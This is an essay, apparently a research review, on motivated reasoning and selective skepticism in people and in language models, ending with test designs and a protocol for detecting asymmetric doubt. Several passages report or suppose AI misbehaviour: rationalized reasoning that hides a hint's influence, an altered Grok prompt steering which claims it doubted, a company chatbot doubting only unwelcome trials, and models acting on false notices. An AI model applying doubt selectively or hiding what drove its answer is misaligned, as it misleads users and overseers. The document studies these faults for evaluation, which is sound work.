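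In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people. The table gives the participants' average ratings of how well each study was done, on a scale from −8 to 8.

| Study rated | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Finds deterrence (1979) | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Finds no deterrence (1979) | −1.6 | −0.3 |
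| Finds deterrence (repeat) | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Finds no deterrence (repeat) | 0.8 | 2.3 |

In both experiments, each side gave the study it agreed with a rating about two or three points higher than the other study.

The other famous result, that reading mixed evidence drives people further apart, has held up less well. The supporters in 1979 said they had become 1.5 points more favorable to the death penalty, and the opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favorable. But when they had read only a card stating a study's result, both groups said they had moved toward whatever the study found. They reported moving away from the unwelcome study only after reading about its methods and the criticisms of it, which gave them something to object to.

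Guess and Coppock got the same pattern using the original procedure, but they think it is misleading. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, and no replication that measured views before and after has found polarization. The original also lacked a control group, since every student read both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied which studies people read, beliefs moved toward the evidence. Among people with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each opposing study lowered it by about as much. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that genuine polarization after mixed evidence was "real but infrequent."

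So people can give an unwelcome study a lower rating and still be partly persuaded by it. The experiments don't show whether they should have shifted their views by more than a quarter of a point.

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez came closer to measuring the evidential standard itself by recording how much evidence people wanted before they stopped looking. In their first experiment, students turned over cards with information about two other students to decide which was more intelligent. They needed less information to conclude that a dislikable student was the less intelligent of the two than to conclude that he was the more intelligent. The psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, wrote that people gave up after looking at only a few cards if they disliked the student.

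In another experiment, described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, researchers told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip of paper. Some heard that a color change would mean they were healthy, and others heard that it would mean they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. Participants who had been told that an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to retest themselves. They also thought of more recent events in their lives that might have affected the test, and rated it as less accurate.

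*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments, with 126 and 136 participants, in which people read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Although asked to be even-handed, participants rated arguments on their own side as stronger. When they listed their thoughts, they mostly argued against the other side and accepted their own. Those who knew most about politics also took longer over the arguments they disagreed with. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had found the same pattern, in which people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, tried more often to refute them and rated them as weaker.

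When Taber and Lodge let people choose whose arguments to read, they tended to choose groups that shared their views. Attitudes also became more extreme, mainly among participants who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly to begin with. Taber and Lodge had criticized the 1979 study for relying on people's own reports of change, and instead measured attitudes before and after. But they measured polarization without a control group that read nothing, which is the other weakness Guess and Coppock point out.

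### Motive or prior belief?

Nearly all these results can also be explained without motives. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seem more plausible to them, given what they already believe. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s could reinterpret every study of motivated reasoning this way.

The saliva test is a good example. Most students are healthy and know it, so a test strip that indicates otherwise is surprising as well as unpleasant, and surprising results deserve a second look. The same students would probably also recheck a bathroom scale that showed them forty pounds lighter, even if the result pleased them. The two explanations, dislike and surprise, are easy to confuse. A definition on LessWrong's *Motivated skepticism* page describes the mistake as applying more skepticism to claims "you don't like (or intuitively disbelieve)," but disbelief,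 unlike dislike, may be a very good reason to doubt a claim.

#### Motivated numeracy

A 2013 study by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues seemed to strengthen the case for motives. They recruited 1,111 American adults and showed some of them a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The patients without the cream did better, since 84 percent of them improved, compared with 75 percent of those who used it. Many people instead conclude that the cream works because 223 is the largest number.

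Other participants saw the same numbers presented as changes in crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. These participants' answers depended on their politics. Partisans who were good with numbers were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their side, compared with about 25 points for those who were poor with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their mathematical skill to protect the views of their political group, an effect they called motivated numeracy.

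Later attempts to replicate this gave mixed results. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested a large probability sample of Americans in 2023 and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Even if the original result held up, prior beliefs alone could explain it. Suppose a skilled reader already believes that gun bans reduce crime. She would check the percentages if a glance at the table suggested that they don't, but she would have no reason to suspect an error if it suggested that they do.

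#### Are both sides equally biased?

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Each experiment gave people information that was identical except for whether it suited their politics, such as the same welfare policy backed by one party or the other. On average, people judged the information more favorably when it suited them. The correlation was 0.245, or a difference of about half a standard deviation. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, so neither side was clearly more biased. But in a survey of 951 visitors to a psychology website, Democrats and Republicans each thought the other side was much more biased.

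Ditto and colleagues left out Taber and Lodge's study because its arguments for the two sides differed in content. If the arguments for gun control were better written, supporters of gun control would look more biased than opponents.

They admit that prior beliefs are "notoriously difficult to rule out completely." As a partial remedy, they included only studies that asked people to evaluate the information itself, and excluded those that recorded only a change in general attitudes. This helps less than it seems to, because a rational reader may also rate an improbable result as lower in quality, as Jonathan Koehler's analysis of scientists' judgments showed.

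James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a related criticism of research on climate change in 2019. Someone who wants only to be accurate may reject a study because their existing beliefs lead them to distrust its source. To an observer, this person looks the same as someone defending their political group. In 2020, Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand extended the argument to standard experiments on political bias. Researchers can randomly assign participants a welcome or an unwelcome result, but not a political party. Democrats and Republicans hold different beliefs about guns, taxes and the climate, so a difference in how they read a study could come from those beliefs instead of from party loyalty.

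One way to avoid this problem is to change only people's goals. Toby Bolsen, Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook did so in a 2014 study of opinions on an American energy law. They told some participants, chosen at random, that they would have to justify their party affiliation and others that they would have to justify their opinion, so prior beliefs should have been about equal in the two groups. Participants who expected to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position than those in the control condition. The instruction may have worked by reminding people of that position, but prior belief alone can't explain the result. The Wason experiment has a similar advantage, since few students can have had earlier opinions about emotional lability and early death.

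Together, these results make it likely that wishes affect how people judge evidence. But we can't tell from them how much of the half standard deviation in the meta-analysis comes from wishes, so that figure is a poor benchmark for "human-like" bias in a language model.

### Models with a political identity

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Saloni Dash, Amélie Reymond and colleagues tried to produce motivated reasoning in eight models by giving them personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Republican or a Democrat. The models then had to tell true news headlines from false ones and solve Kahan's problem with the table of numbers, two tasks taken from research on people.

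Models with personas were up to 9 percent worse at telling true headlines from false ones than the same models without personas. On the gun-control table, models with political personas were up to 90 percent more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited the persona's politics. Instructions meant to reduce the bias mostly didn't help.

The largest effect the researchers found, 90 percent, is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 40 to 76 percent correct or from 10 to 19 percent. Still, a model that can work out the percentages for one political character but not for another applies a standard that depends on the conclusion.

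It is less clear that this is motivated reasoning. Asking a model to answer as a conservative means asking it to predict what a conservative would say. Kahan's experiment was widely reported, so its result is probably in the training data of every model that Dash and colleagues tested. A model could reproduce the bias just by accurately imitating the people in that experiment.

Personas also change a model's performance where no motive is plausible. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), researchers gave models reasoning problems along with unrelated personas. Scores were 33 percent lower on average with the persona of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied person. The models had picked up a stereotype about disabled people, and a stereotype of how Republicans or Democrats read statistics could likewise produce the result on gun control.

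### Models without one

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments without personas on ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. One of the researchers, Druckman, had helped run three of the original experiments. The originals had 8,558 participants in total, and the team aimed for 3,574 answers from each model.

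The first of the four was the 2014 energy study. In the second, people gave their views on fracking and carbon nanotubes after reading scientific information, some of it presented as politically contested and some followed by corrections. The third covered oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill, and varied the strength of the arguments and how divided the parties seemed. The fourth covered tax cuts and an education bill, and also varied whether the proposal would affect the reader personally.

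Pate and colleagues ranked the conditions of each experiment by how much they increased support, once for people and once for each model, and scored how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. No model matched people closely. The highest score was 0.53, for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in the energy study, but the same model scored −0.26 in the study of drilling and immigration.

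The models' opinions also followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. This agreement was 0.79 and 0.90 for people in the two studies that measured it, and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 for the models. Asking models to write out their reasons mostly improved the agreement but didn't make their responses to the experiments more like people's.

Models often refused to give an opinion, sometimes explaining that an AI doesn't have any. Only three of the ten answered often enough for the researchers to compare their opinions in all four studies. Refusals also depended on the prompt's wording. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku refused mainly when the prompt asked it to justify a party affiliation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused mainly when the prompt didn't mention justification. The rankings therefore cover only the cases where a model answered. Most of the ten were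 also small, inexpensive models, much less capable than the strongest ones now available.

### How both results can hold

The most important difference is that a model without a persona has no party. Telling people they will have to justify being a Democrat gives them a side to defend, but it doesn't give one to a model that hasn't been told to be a Democrat. Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democratic participants where they could, because most models lean left, but a model can lean left without belonging to a party and wanting to agree with its leaders. The missing effect is therefore close to what we should expect.

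The two teams also measured different things. Dash and colleagues checked whether a model got a sum right more often when the answer suited its persona. Pate and colleagues checked whether a set of conditions affected models in the same order as people. A model could be strongly biased and still fail the second test if its bias didn't vary with the conditions that affect people.

One part of the replication seems to contradict the persona study. Pate and colleagues repeated the fracking and nanotubes experiment with personas that included party, ideology, age and income, and the models still didn't match people, with every score below 0.24. They take this to suggest that motivational cues don't affect models even with personas, but one experiment on some of the models is limited support for that conclusion. The experiment also averaged support across a mixed population, so if Republican personas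 moved one way and Democratic personas the other, much of the effect would disappear. Dash and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers that suited a persona with answers that didn't.

A clearer test would give the same models the same table of numbers under three conditions: no persona, a political persona, and a request to predict how a person of that party would answer. If the answers given with the persona matched the predictions, imitation would be enough to explain the persona effect.

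Ordinary chatbots could still be selectively skeptical despite these results. Pate and colleagues tested whether cues that sway people also sway models. Their experiments were not designed to detect a model that habitually doubts one kind of claim regardless of the cue.

### Can a model be motivated?

Whether a language model can have desires is disputed, and some philosophers would say it is a mistake to attribute motives to one at all. Kunda's definition of motivation doesn't settle the question. She took it to mean "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and deliberately left open how the mind represents such motives.

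Researchers who apply the term "motivated reasoning" to models usually define it by what the reasoning does. For example, *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) uses the term when a hint in the question changes a model's answer and the model's written reasoning justifies the new answer without mentioning the hint. This definition doesn't require the model to want the hinted answer.

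Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, go further and conclude that models behave as if they have motivation. They asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models gave similar ratings when asked again, and when choosing between two tasks, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, as graded by another model (0.33 to 0.41). Nahum and colleagues add that a model's rating doesn't imply any inner experience.

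Simpler explanations fit much of this. The type of task accounted for 68 percent of the variation in the models' ratings of their own motivation. They rated coding high and tasks like counting to a billion low, as a model would learn to do from text by people who find counting dull. No model can finish counting to a billion, so work on that task will get a poor grade whatever the motivation rating. The researchers also told models that a task was probably too difficult and that there was "no point in trying hard." The models then wrote shorter and worse answers, but they may have been following an instruction. Promises of money and other encouragement raised the ratings without reliably improving the work.

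The study also concerns motivation to do a task, but motivated reasoning requires a preference for a conclusion. Someone can be eager to review a drug trial without caring which drug works better.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a functional view of desires, on which a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them is a reliable way to predict what it will do. The standard objection is that this view attributes desires to too many things, because even a thermostat would want the room to be 68 degrees. A reasonable reply is that we should attribute desires only when doing so helps us predict something that a simpler description doesn't. We can predict everything the thermostat does just by knowing that the heating comes on below 68. The persona experiments so far give little reason to attribute motives to models by the same test, because we can predict the same results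 by assuming that the model answers as it expects a person with the assigned persona to answer.

Calling a model's reasoning motivated in the functional sense implies predictions about its behavior, but not that it has feelings. If the preferred conclusion changes and the evidence stays the same, the model should start doubting the evidence against the new conclusion instead. The doubt should affect what the model checks as well as what it concludes. If Kunda's account applies, the model should also drop its doubt when it can't find a reasonable-sounding objection. The doubt should also appear on unfamiliar subjects, where the model can't be repeating an argument it has read.

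Suppose experimenters write a system prompt in which a drug company sets up a chatbot and names one of its products, a drug the experimenters have invented. They give the chatbot a trial in which the company's drug does worse than a rival, and it objects that the trial had only 60 patients. When they swap the drugs' names so that the company's drug does better, the chatbot doesn't mention the number of patients. It has no earlier evidence about either drug, so a prior can't easily explain the difference. The chatbot might still be imitating the way company employees write. But if it showed this pattern consistently, with new products and new kinds of evidence, the imitation would have all the effects that a motive has in Kunda's theory. A functionalist would call that a motive and someone who thinks that desires require experience would not, but both would expect the same behavior from the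 chatbot.

The wish behind a model's reasoning may also be someone else's. If the altered prompt that Grok printed in May 2025 was genuine, an employee's preference about South Africa determined which claims the model doubted. The people who score a model's answers during training could also pass on their preferences without intending to. Unlike Kunda's student, who has to hide her bias from herself to feel objective, a model can take on a bias from its developers without deceiving itself. The developers may not know that they introduced it.

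## How can a test separate principled doubt from asymmetric doubt?

Selective skepticism shows up only as a difference between answers, so every test compares a model's response to a piece of evidence with its response to comparable evidence for the opposite conclusion. Researchers can use five main designs. Each leaves open some innocent explanation, so a convincing result requires more than one design.

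### Swapping the conclusion

The simplest test keeps a study's method fixed and changes its result. A tester writes up a trial that compares two drugs, makes a copy in which the other drug works better, and asks the model to rate the quality of each version in a separate conversation. If the ratings differ consistently over many pairs, the result must be affecting them.

A model's judgment of a study should sometimes depend on the result, because a surprising result is a fair reason to doubt a study of uncertain quality. Testers can limit this effect by inventing the drugs being studied, so that neither result is surprising. They can also ask narrow questions on which the result has little bearing, such as whether the researchers assigned patients at random.

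The two results also have to be equally strong evidence in opposite directions, and "it works" and "it doesn't work" usually aren't. Suppose a trial detects a real effect 80 percent of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5 percent of the time. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16, in favor of the effect, while a negative result has a ratio of only 95/20, or 4.75, against it, so a model is right to give the positive result more weight. A test can avoid this problem by using pairs like "drug A beat drug B" and "drug B beat drug A."

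A gap in ratings doesn't show which rating was wrong, since the model may be too harsh on one conclusion or too easy on the other. To find out, the tester needs some studies that are known to be flawed. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,858 pairs, each made up of a proposal based on a published machine-learning paper and a flawed version of that proposal. For each pair, a language model summarized a real experiment as a proposal, planned one flaw, such as letting test data leak into training, and edited it in. The typical edit changed 2 percent of a text of about 1,050 words. Based on a check by graduate students and PhDs, the researchers estimate that 86 percent of the pairs are valid.

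The best models chose the sound proposal in both orders of presentation for 78 to 79 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. Order strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 66 percent of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs. Models also tended to choose flawed designs that looked more specific or more transparent, and one model praised a proposal for disclosing the leak that invalidated it.

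The test must use flaws subtle enough for bias to affect whether a model objects to them. A model will reject a glaring error whatever conclusion it supports, so a test full of glaring errors would make a biased model look fair. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of how models judge research ideas, put datasets and metrics from the wrong field into 100 sound proposals. Models could detect these severe mismatches, but they weren't critical enough of subtler, naturally occurring flaws.

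### Asking for a verdict before the result

A tester can instead ask the model to rate a study from its methods alone, then reveal the result and ask whether the rating stands. Journals do something similar with registered reports, which they accept based on the study plan, before the results are known. If a drug company's chatbot says 60 patients are enough, then says 60 are too few after learning that the company's drug lost, the result prompted the objection.

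A model is sometimes right to change its mind after seeing a result, because the result can reveal a problem that wasn't visible in the plan, such as an effect too large to be believable. The tester therefore needs to show the model the opposite result in other conversations and compare how often it changes its mind after each result.

Asking a model to rate a study's method before it sees the results can also change the behavior being tested. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent five models false notices requesting things like payments and passwords. The models usually rated each notice's credibility before deciding what to do. When the researchers dropped the rating step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. Similarly, a model that has already approved a method may stick to that judgment because the approval is now part of the text it is continuing.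 Most users paste in a whole paper at once, so they could encounter a bias that this test hides. To avoid this problem, a test can collect blind ratings in some conversations and ratings of the complete study in others.

### Matching true and false evidence in both directions

The tester can also vary whether the evidence is true, using four versions of a claim that the model can check: a true reassurance, a false reassurance, a true alarm and a false alarm. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) used this design on models that audit computer code. A discerning model doubts the false versions more than the true ones, by about the same amount for reassurances and alarms. If a model catches false alarms but accepts equally false reassurances, or the reverse, its doubt depends on whether the claim is reassuring or alarming.

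Such comparisons can mislead when a model has more room to move one way than the other. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes models that estimated a patient's risk of needing ventilation. Evidence that the patient was getting worse moved the estimates more than matched evidence of improvement. But an estimate of 10 percent can rise by 90 points and fall by only 10. After the researchers adjusted for this, the imbalance remained for moderate and strong evidence, but they found that unequal room had contributed to it for weak evidence. A hospital may want to act quickly on bad news, which would justify responding earlier but would not justify stating a higher risk.

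Checking that a model starts out neutral isn't enough. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that some models that looked impartial without pressure were more easily swayed by pressure in one direction than by the same pressure in the opposite direction.

### Measuring the shift in log odds

Ratings of quality mix up what a model thinks of the study with what it thinks of the claim. To separate the two, a tester can ask for the probability of the claim, present the study, and ask again. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the study divided by the odds before it give the likelihood ratio the model has in effect assigned. In logarithms this is a subtraction:

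log odds after − log odds before = log of the implied likelihood ratio

Suppose a model reads one study supporting each of two claims, and its confidence rises from 50 to 80 percent on the first claim and from 5 to 17 percent on the second. The rises are 30 and 12 points, but both multiply the odds by about 4, so the model has given the two studies equal weight. If its confidence in the second claim had risen only to 8 percent, the multiplier would have been about 1.7. A low prior can't justify the smaller multiplier, because the starting odds already include the prior. The tester would still have to rule out a relevant difference between the sources before calling the doubt asymmetric.

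*BASIL* (2025), a method for studying sycophancy, also asks the model how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The researchers then calculate what the final probability should be and compare it with the model's answer. This catches incoherence, but a coherent model can still be biased. It might assign an unwelcome result nearly the same probability whether the claim is true or false, which would justify only a tiny shift in its final probability. Testers therefore have to compare these estimates across mirrored studies.

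Models are difficult to test with this kind of questioning. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one of two hospital workers was a doctor and the other a nurse, and that one of them had performed surgery. In at least 99 percent of trials, the models put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. Claude's final answers also depended on the order of the questions. They were all 100 percent when the questions about likelihoods came first, but had a median of 95 percent when those questions came last.

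*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) had the model score the evidence separately under each hypothesis, because asking directly for a likelihood ratio gave inflated numbers that often pointed in the wrong direction. Only a difference between mirrored cases is evidence of bias. A small shift alone isn't enough, because every model in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) shifted its beliefs less than the theorem requires.

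A tester can also set the prior. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave AI agents identical market data and changed one sentence about earlier research. The share of cases in which the Opus agent concluded that market timing worked was 32 percent when it was told that timing was very unlikely to work, 46 percent when it was told nothing about earlier research, and 61 percent when it was told of a genuine signal. Earlier research should carry some weight, so these differences don't establish a fault, but they suggest how large a gap priors alone might produce.

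### Asking the model to state its standard

In the last design, the tester asks the model to list the evidence that would convince it that drug A is better than drug B and, in a separate conversation, the evidence that would convince it of the reverse. If the lists differ for no good reason, that is already a sign of asymmetric doubt. If they match, the tester presents one study for each conclusion, each meeting every item on the list, and checks whether the model accepts both.

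This would expose the imaginary Science Czar who thinks of a new demand each time researchers meet the last one. A fair judge may also add demands, since nobody can list every possible flaw in advance, but would apply them to both drugs.

A model may also state a fair standard that has little influence on its verdicts. The models Vitali and Banaji tested did well on the doctor and nurse problem, in which it is reasonable to think the man is somewhat more likely to be the doctor. But when told about a person who had reasoned the same way, the models condemned that person, even more than people do. A standard that treats both drugs alike could still be bad, as the tobacco industry's rule for epidemiology was.

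### A moved threshold or a loss of skill?

Suppose a tester applies the conclusion swap to both sound and flawed studies and gets these results from a hypothetical model. A congenial conclusion is one the model tends to favor.

| Conclusion | Sound studies accepted | Flawed studies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 90% | 60% |
| Uncongenial | 60% | 20% |

The model rejects more studies, both sound and flawed, when their conclusions go against its bias. With equal numbers of sound and flawed studies, its accuracy is 65 percent when the conclusions match its bias and 70 percent when they go against it. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would miss this asymmetry.

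Signal detection theory, first developed for radar and later adapted to human judgment, splits such results into two parts, discrimination and criterion. It assumes that each study gives the judge an impression of soundness, that sound studies give a stronger impression on average, and that the judge accepts any study whose impression is above some threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of sound and flawed studies. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative when the judge accepts studies easily and positive when the judge is strict.

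d′ = z(sound accepted) − z(flawed accepted)

c = −½ × [z(sound accepted) + z(flawed accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 16 percent about −1. Among congenial studies, z is 1.28 for sound ones and 0.25 for flawed ones, so d′ is 1.03 and c is −0.77. Among uncongenial studies, z is 0.25 for sound ones and −0.84 for flawed ones, so d′ is 1.09 and c is 0.29.

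The model is therefore about equally good at telling sound studies from flawed ones in both cases (d′ of about 1.0 and 1.1), but its threshold moved from −0.8 to +0.3. The next table compares this shift with two other faults.

| Pattern | Congenial: sound / flawed accepted | Uncongenial: sound / flawed accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold | 90% / 60% | 60% / 20% | 1.0, then 1.1 | −0.8, then +0.3 |
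| Blanket skepticism | 60% / 20% | 60% / 20% | 1.1 both times | +0.3 both times |
| Lost discernment | 90% / 60% | 81% / 75% | 1.0, then 0.2 | −0.8 both times |

A blanket skeptic is strict about everything. A model that has lost its discernment still accepts most studies that conflict with its leanings, but it can hardly tell which of them are good. That model would need more skill at recognizing flaws, whereas a model that only sets a stricter threshold for those studies already has the skill and would need to apply the same standard to every study.

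Real models show similar patterns. Kanaan and colleagues found that a warning about misinformation cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions on false notices from 29 to 7 percent, but also its correct actions on genuine notices from 89 to 48 percent. By the formulas above, c rose from about −0.3 to +0.8 while d′ fell from 1.8 to 1.4, so the warning mostly made the model more suspicious of both kinds of notice.

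A model that rarely answers yes may also still be able to tell the cases apart. In a pilot reported in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 identified at most 14 percent of its own chat messages as AI-written. Yet its confidence ratings were higher for AI messages than for human ones 69 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. Confidence ratings are therefore worth collecting along with yes-or-no answers.

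#### Is the moved threshold justified?

A moved threshold can be fair. If most studies with a certain conclusion are flawed, a judge who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should be stricter with them. In signal detection theory, such a judge's best threshold is where c × d′ equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a study is flawed. By this formula, the invented model's thresholds would suit a judge who thought that 69 percent of congenial studies and 42 percent of uncongenial ones were sound. Someone defending the model would have to provide evidence for a difference that large.

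The tester could try to remove this excuse by telling the model that half the studies of each kind are sound. But models don't use such information reliably. Laubrock found that models that had only been pretrained adjusted too little when told how common each kind of text was, while most models further trained as assistants adjusted too much.

#### How many studies does the test need?

It is easier to show that the threshold moved than to show that skill stayed equal. With 100 studies in each of the four groups, the difference in threshold (c) would be 1.1, give or take about 0.3, which is clearly different from zero. The difference in skill (d′) would be 0.1, give or take about 0.6, so the test could miss a substantial change in skill. Four times as many studies would halve both margins.

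Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, ran into this limit. They had three models check worked solutions to math problems, sometimes after an exchange in which the model had already checked and repaired a different solution. Testing each model with five wordings of the instructions gave 15 comparisons. The earlier exchange made the models more lenient in all 15, and in 13 the change in c remained significant after correction for the number of tests. No change in d′ remained significant, but they note that their test was half as sensitive to d′, and most of the changes were toward better discrimination. They conclude only that any gain in skill was too small to detect.

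Their leniency was also an improvement, because 82 percent of the 50 false alarms examined from one model were simply wrong. A change in threshold counts as selective skepticism only if it depends on the conclusion and has no justification.

### Ceilings, wording and recognition

Ceiling effects can hide bias as well as create it. If a model accepts every sound study whatever its conclusion, the tester can't tell how close it came to rejecting any. (The value of z is also infinite at 0 and 100 percent, so researchers usually add half a response to each count.) Coarse scales can also hide bias. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a model that graded answers about science from 0 to 3 gave nearly all of them a 0 or a 3, whether or not the user sounded skeptical. A continuous measure of the same answers showed that one model, Llama, almost tripled its use of language asserting the scientific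 consensus when the user sounded skeptical.

Changing a conclusion often changes other words too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked a model to pad sentences with harmless filler, but it inserted phrases such as "as is well known," which add a claim. Most human readers thought the meaning had changed in 67 percent of the first batch of 46 padded sentences. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't help, but a program that searched for a fixed list of phrases reduced the figure to 11 percent.

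Famous studies are a problem because a model's answer may reflect their reputation. If a tester reversed the result of the *Lancet* paper on MMR and autism, the answer might still be based on the paper's retraction. Laubrock avoided this by using chat messages that students had written for the project and local newspaper articles that had apparently never been digitized. False recognition can also be a problem. Ebadian and colleagues describe a model that misquoted the original paper, supposedly from memory, and chose the flawed proposal because it matched the misquotation.

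Using invented studies on invented subjects prevents the model from recognizing the studies and removes most of the influence of its prior beliefs. But a model that is unfair only about vaccines will look fair when tested on an imaginary drug. A good test therefore needs invented studies on real subjects to find the bias, and invented studies on invented subjects to see whether it extends to cases where the model has no prior beliefs.

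### Can another model do the grading?

If the model answers "accept" or "reject," a simple program can count the answers. Open-ended replies are harder to score because someone has to rate how much doubt each one expresses. Researchers often give this job to a second model, called a judge, which may have its own biases.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) compared three models as judges for a test of political even-handedness. Cohere's Command A rated its own answers even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. Google's judge rated 85.9 percent of the answer pairs even-handed, while OpenAI's rated 97.2 percent of the same pairs even-handed. The researchers examined 12 of the disagreements by hand and sided with Google's judge in 11. In some of these, the tested model had listed the arguments a user asked for and then rebutted each one, which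 OpenAI's judge had counted as full help. All three judges agreed on which side got less help, so the direction of a measured bias may be more reliable than its size.

A judge should notice changes that matter and ignore the rest. Chen and colleagues measured both abilities in seven models. They edited scientific claims, either changing only the form, for example by reordering clauses, or making the claim go further than its evidence. For instance, an edit could extend "The method may improve performance in this basin" to all basins, or remove "may." Three people decided whether each edit had changed the claim's meaning, and different families of models wrote, checked and judged the edits.

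On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the edits that didn't matter, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of those that did. The best judge on the second measure, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to change its verdict after more than two in five of the edits that mattered. The test needs both measures because a judge could score perfectly on the first by never changing its verdict, or on the second by changing it after every edit. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may do better.

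Judges were especially bad at noticing the removal of a hedge such as "may," which changed their verdict only 21 percent of the time. Selective skepticism often consists of hedges, so if a judge like these finds no difference between a model's answers on two mirrored claims, it may have missed one. A difference it does find is stronger evidence, provided the judge has also proved steady when only the wording changes.

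Some judges are also inconsistent. The four tested in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of the policy they applied as to real changes in it. The format of the request also matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested two judges in eight settings and found that asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five. In seven settings, it also made verdicts change least between strict, neutral and permissive instructions.

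### A protocol

A researcher could combine these designs as follows. The numbers are suggestions.

1. Choose 40 subjects, half real and half invented, and write two opposite claims about each, such as "drug A works better" and "drug B works better." Record in advance which claim the model is expected to favor and why. For an invented subject, a system prompt can supply the reason, for instance by making the model the chatbot of the company that sells drug A.
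2. Write ten short studies on each subject. Make a flawed copy of each with a single edit, then give both copies both conclusions. This produces 1,600 texts, 400 for each combination of quality and conclusion.
3. Have three people who don't know the purpose of the test check that each flaw is real and that swapping the conclusion changes nothing else. Drop the items they can't agree on. Try the rest on a different model and replace any flaw that it always or never catches.
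4. In separate conversations, ask the tested model how probable each claim is and what evidence would be enough to establish it.
5. Show each text in a new conversation. Ask whether the study is sound, how confident the model is from 0 to 100, and how probable the claim now is. Use five wordings of the questions, vary their order, and repeat each several times, since a small change in a model's tendencies won't appear in a single answer.
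6. For a quarter of the studies, run extra conversations in which the model rates the method before it learns the result. Compare these ratings with those from step 5.
7. Calculate d′ and c for each conclusion, and the shift in log odds for each study. Report real and invented subjects separately. Work out the margins of error by resampling whole subjects, because ten studies of one drug are not ten independent tests.
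8. If a model grades the written explanations, choose one from a different developer and replace the names of the drugs with neutral labels, so that it can't tell which conclusion is congenial. Measure how often it notices added or deleted hedges and how often it is misled by mere rewording. Have people grade a sample as well.
9. Decide before collecting any data what will count as asymmetric doubt. A reasonable rule is that c must be higher for uncongenial conclusions in all five wordings, by more than the stated priors and any documented difference in study quality could justify, and that equally good studies must shift the log odds less when their conclusion is uncongenial. If c is high for both conclusions, report blanket skepticism. If d′ falls for uncongenial ones, report a loss of discernment, which can occur together with a moved threshold.

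## Which evidence do models check, and which do they accept?

Models examine some kinds of evidence closely and take other kinds on trust. Experiments have found a fairly clear case of asymmetric doubt in models that audit code. Most other results show only that models weigh evidence badly, whatever it supports.

### Alarms and assurances in code audits

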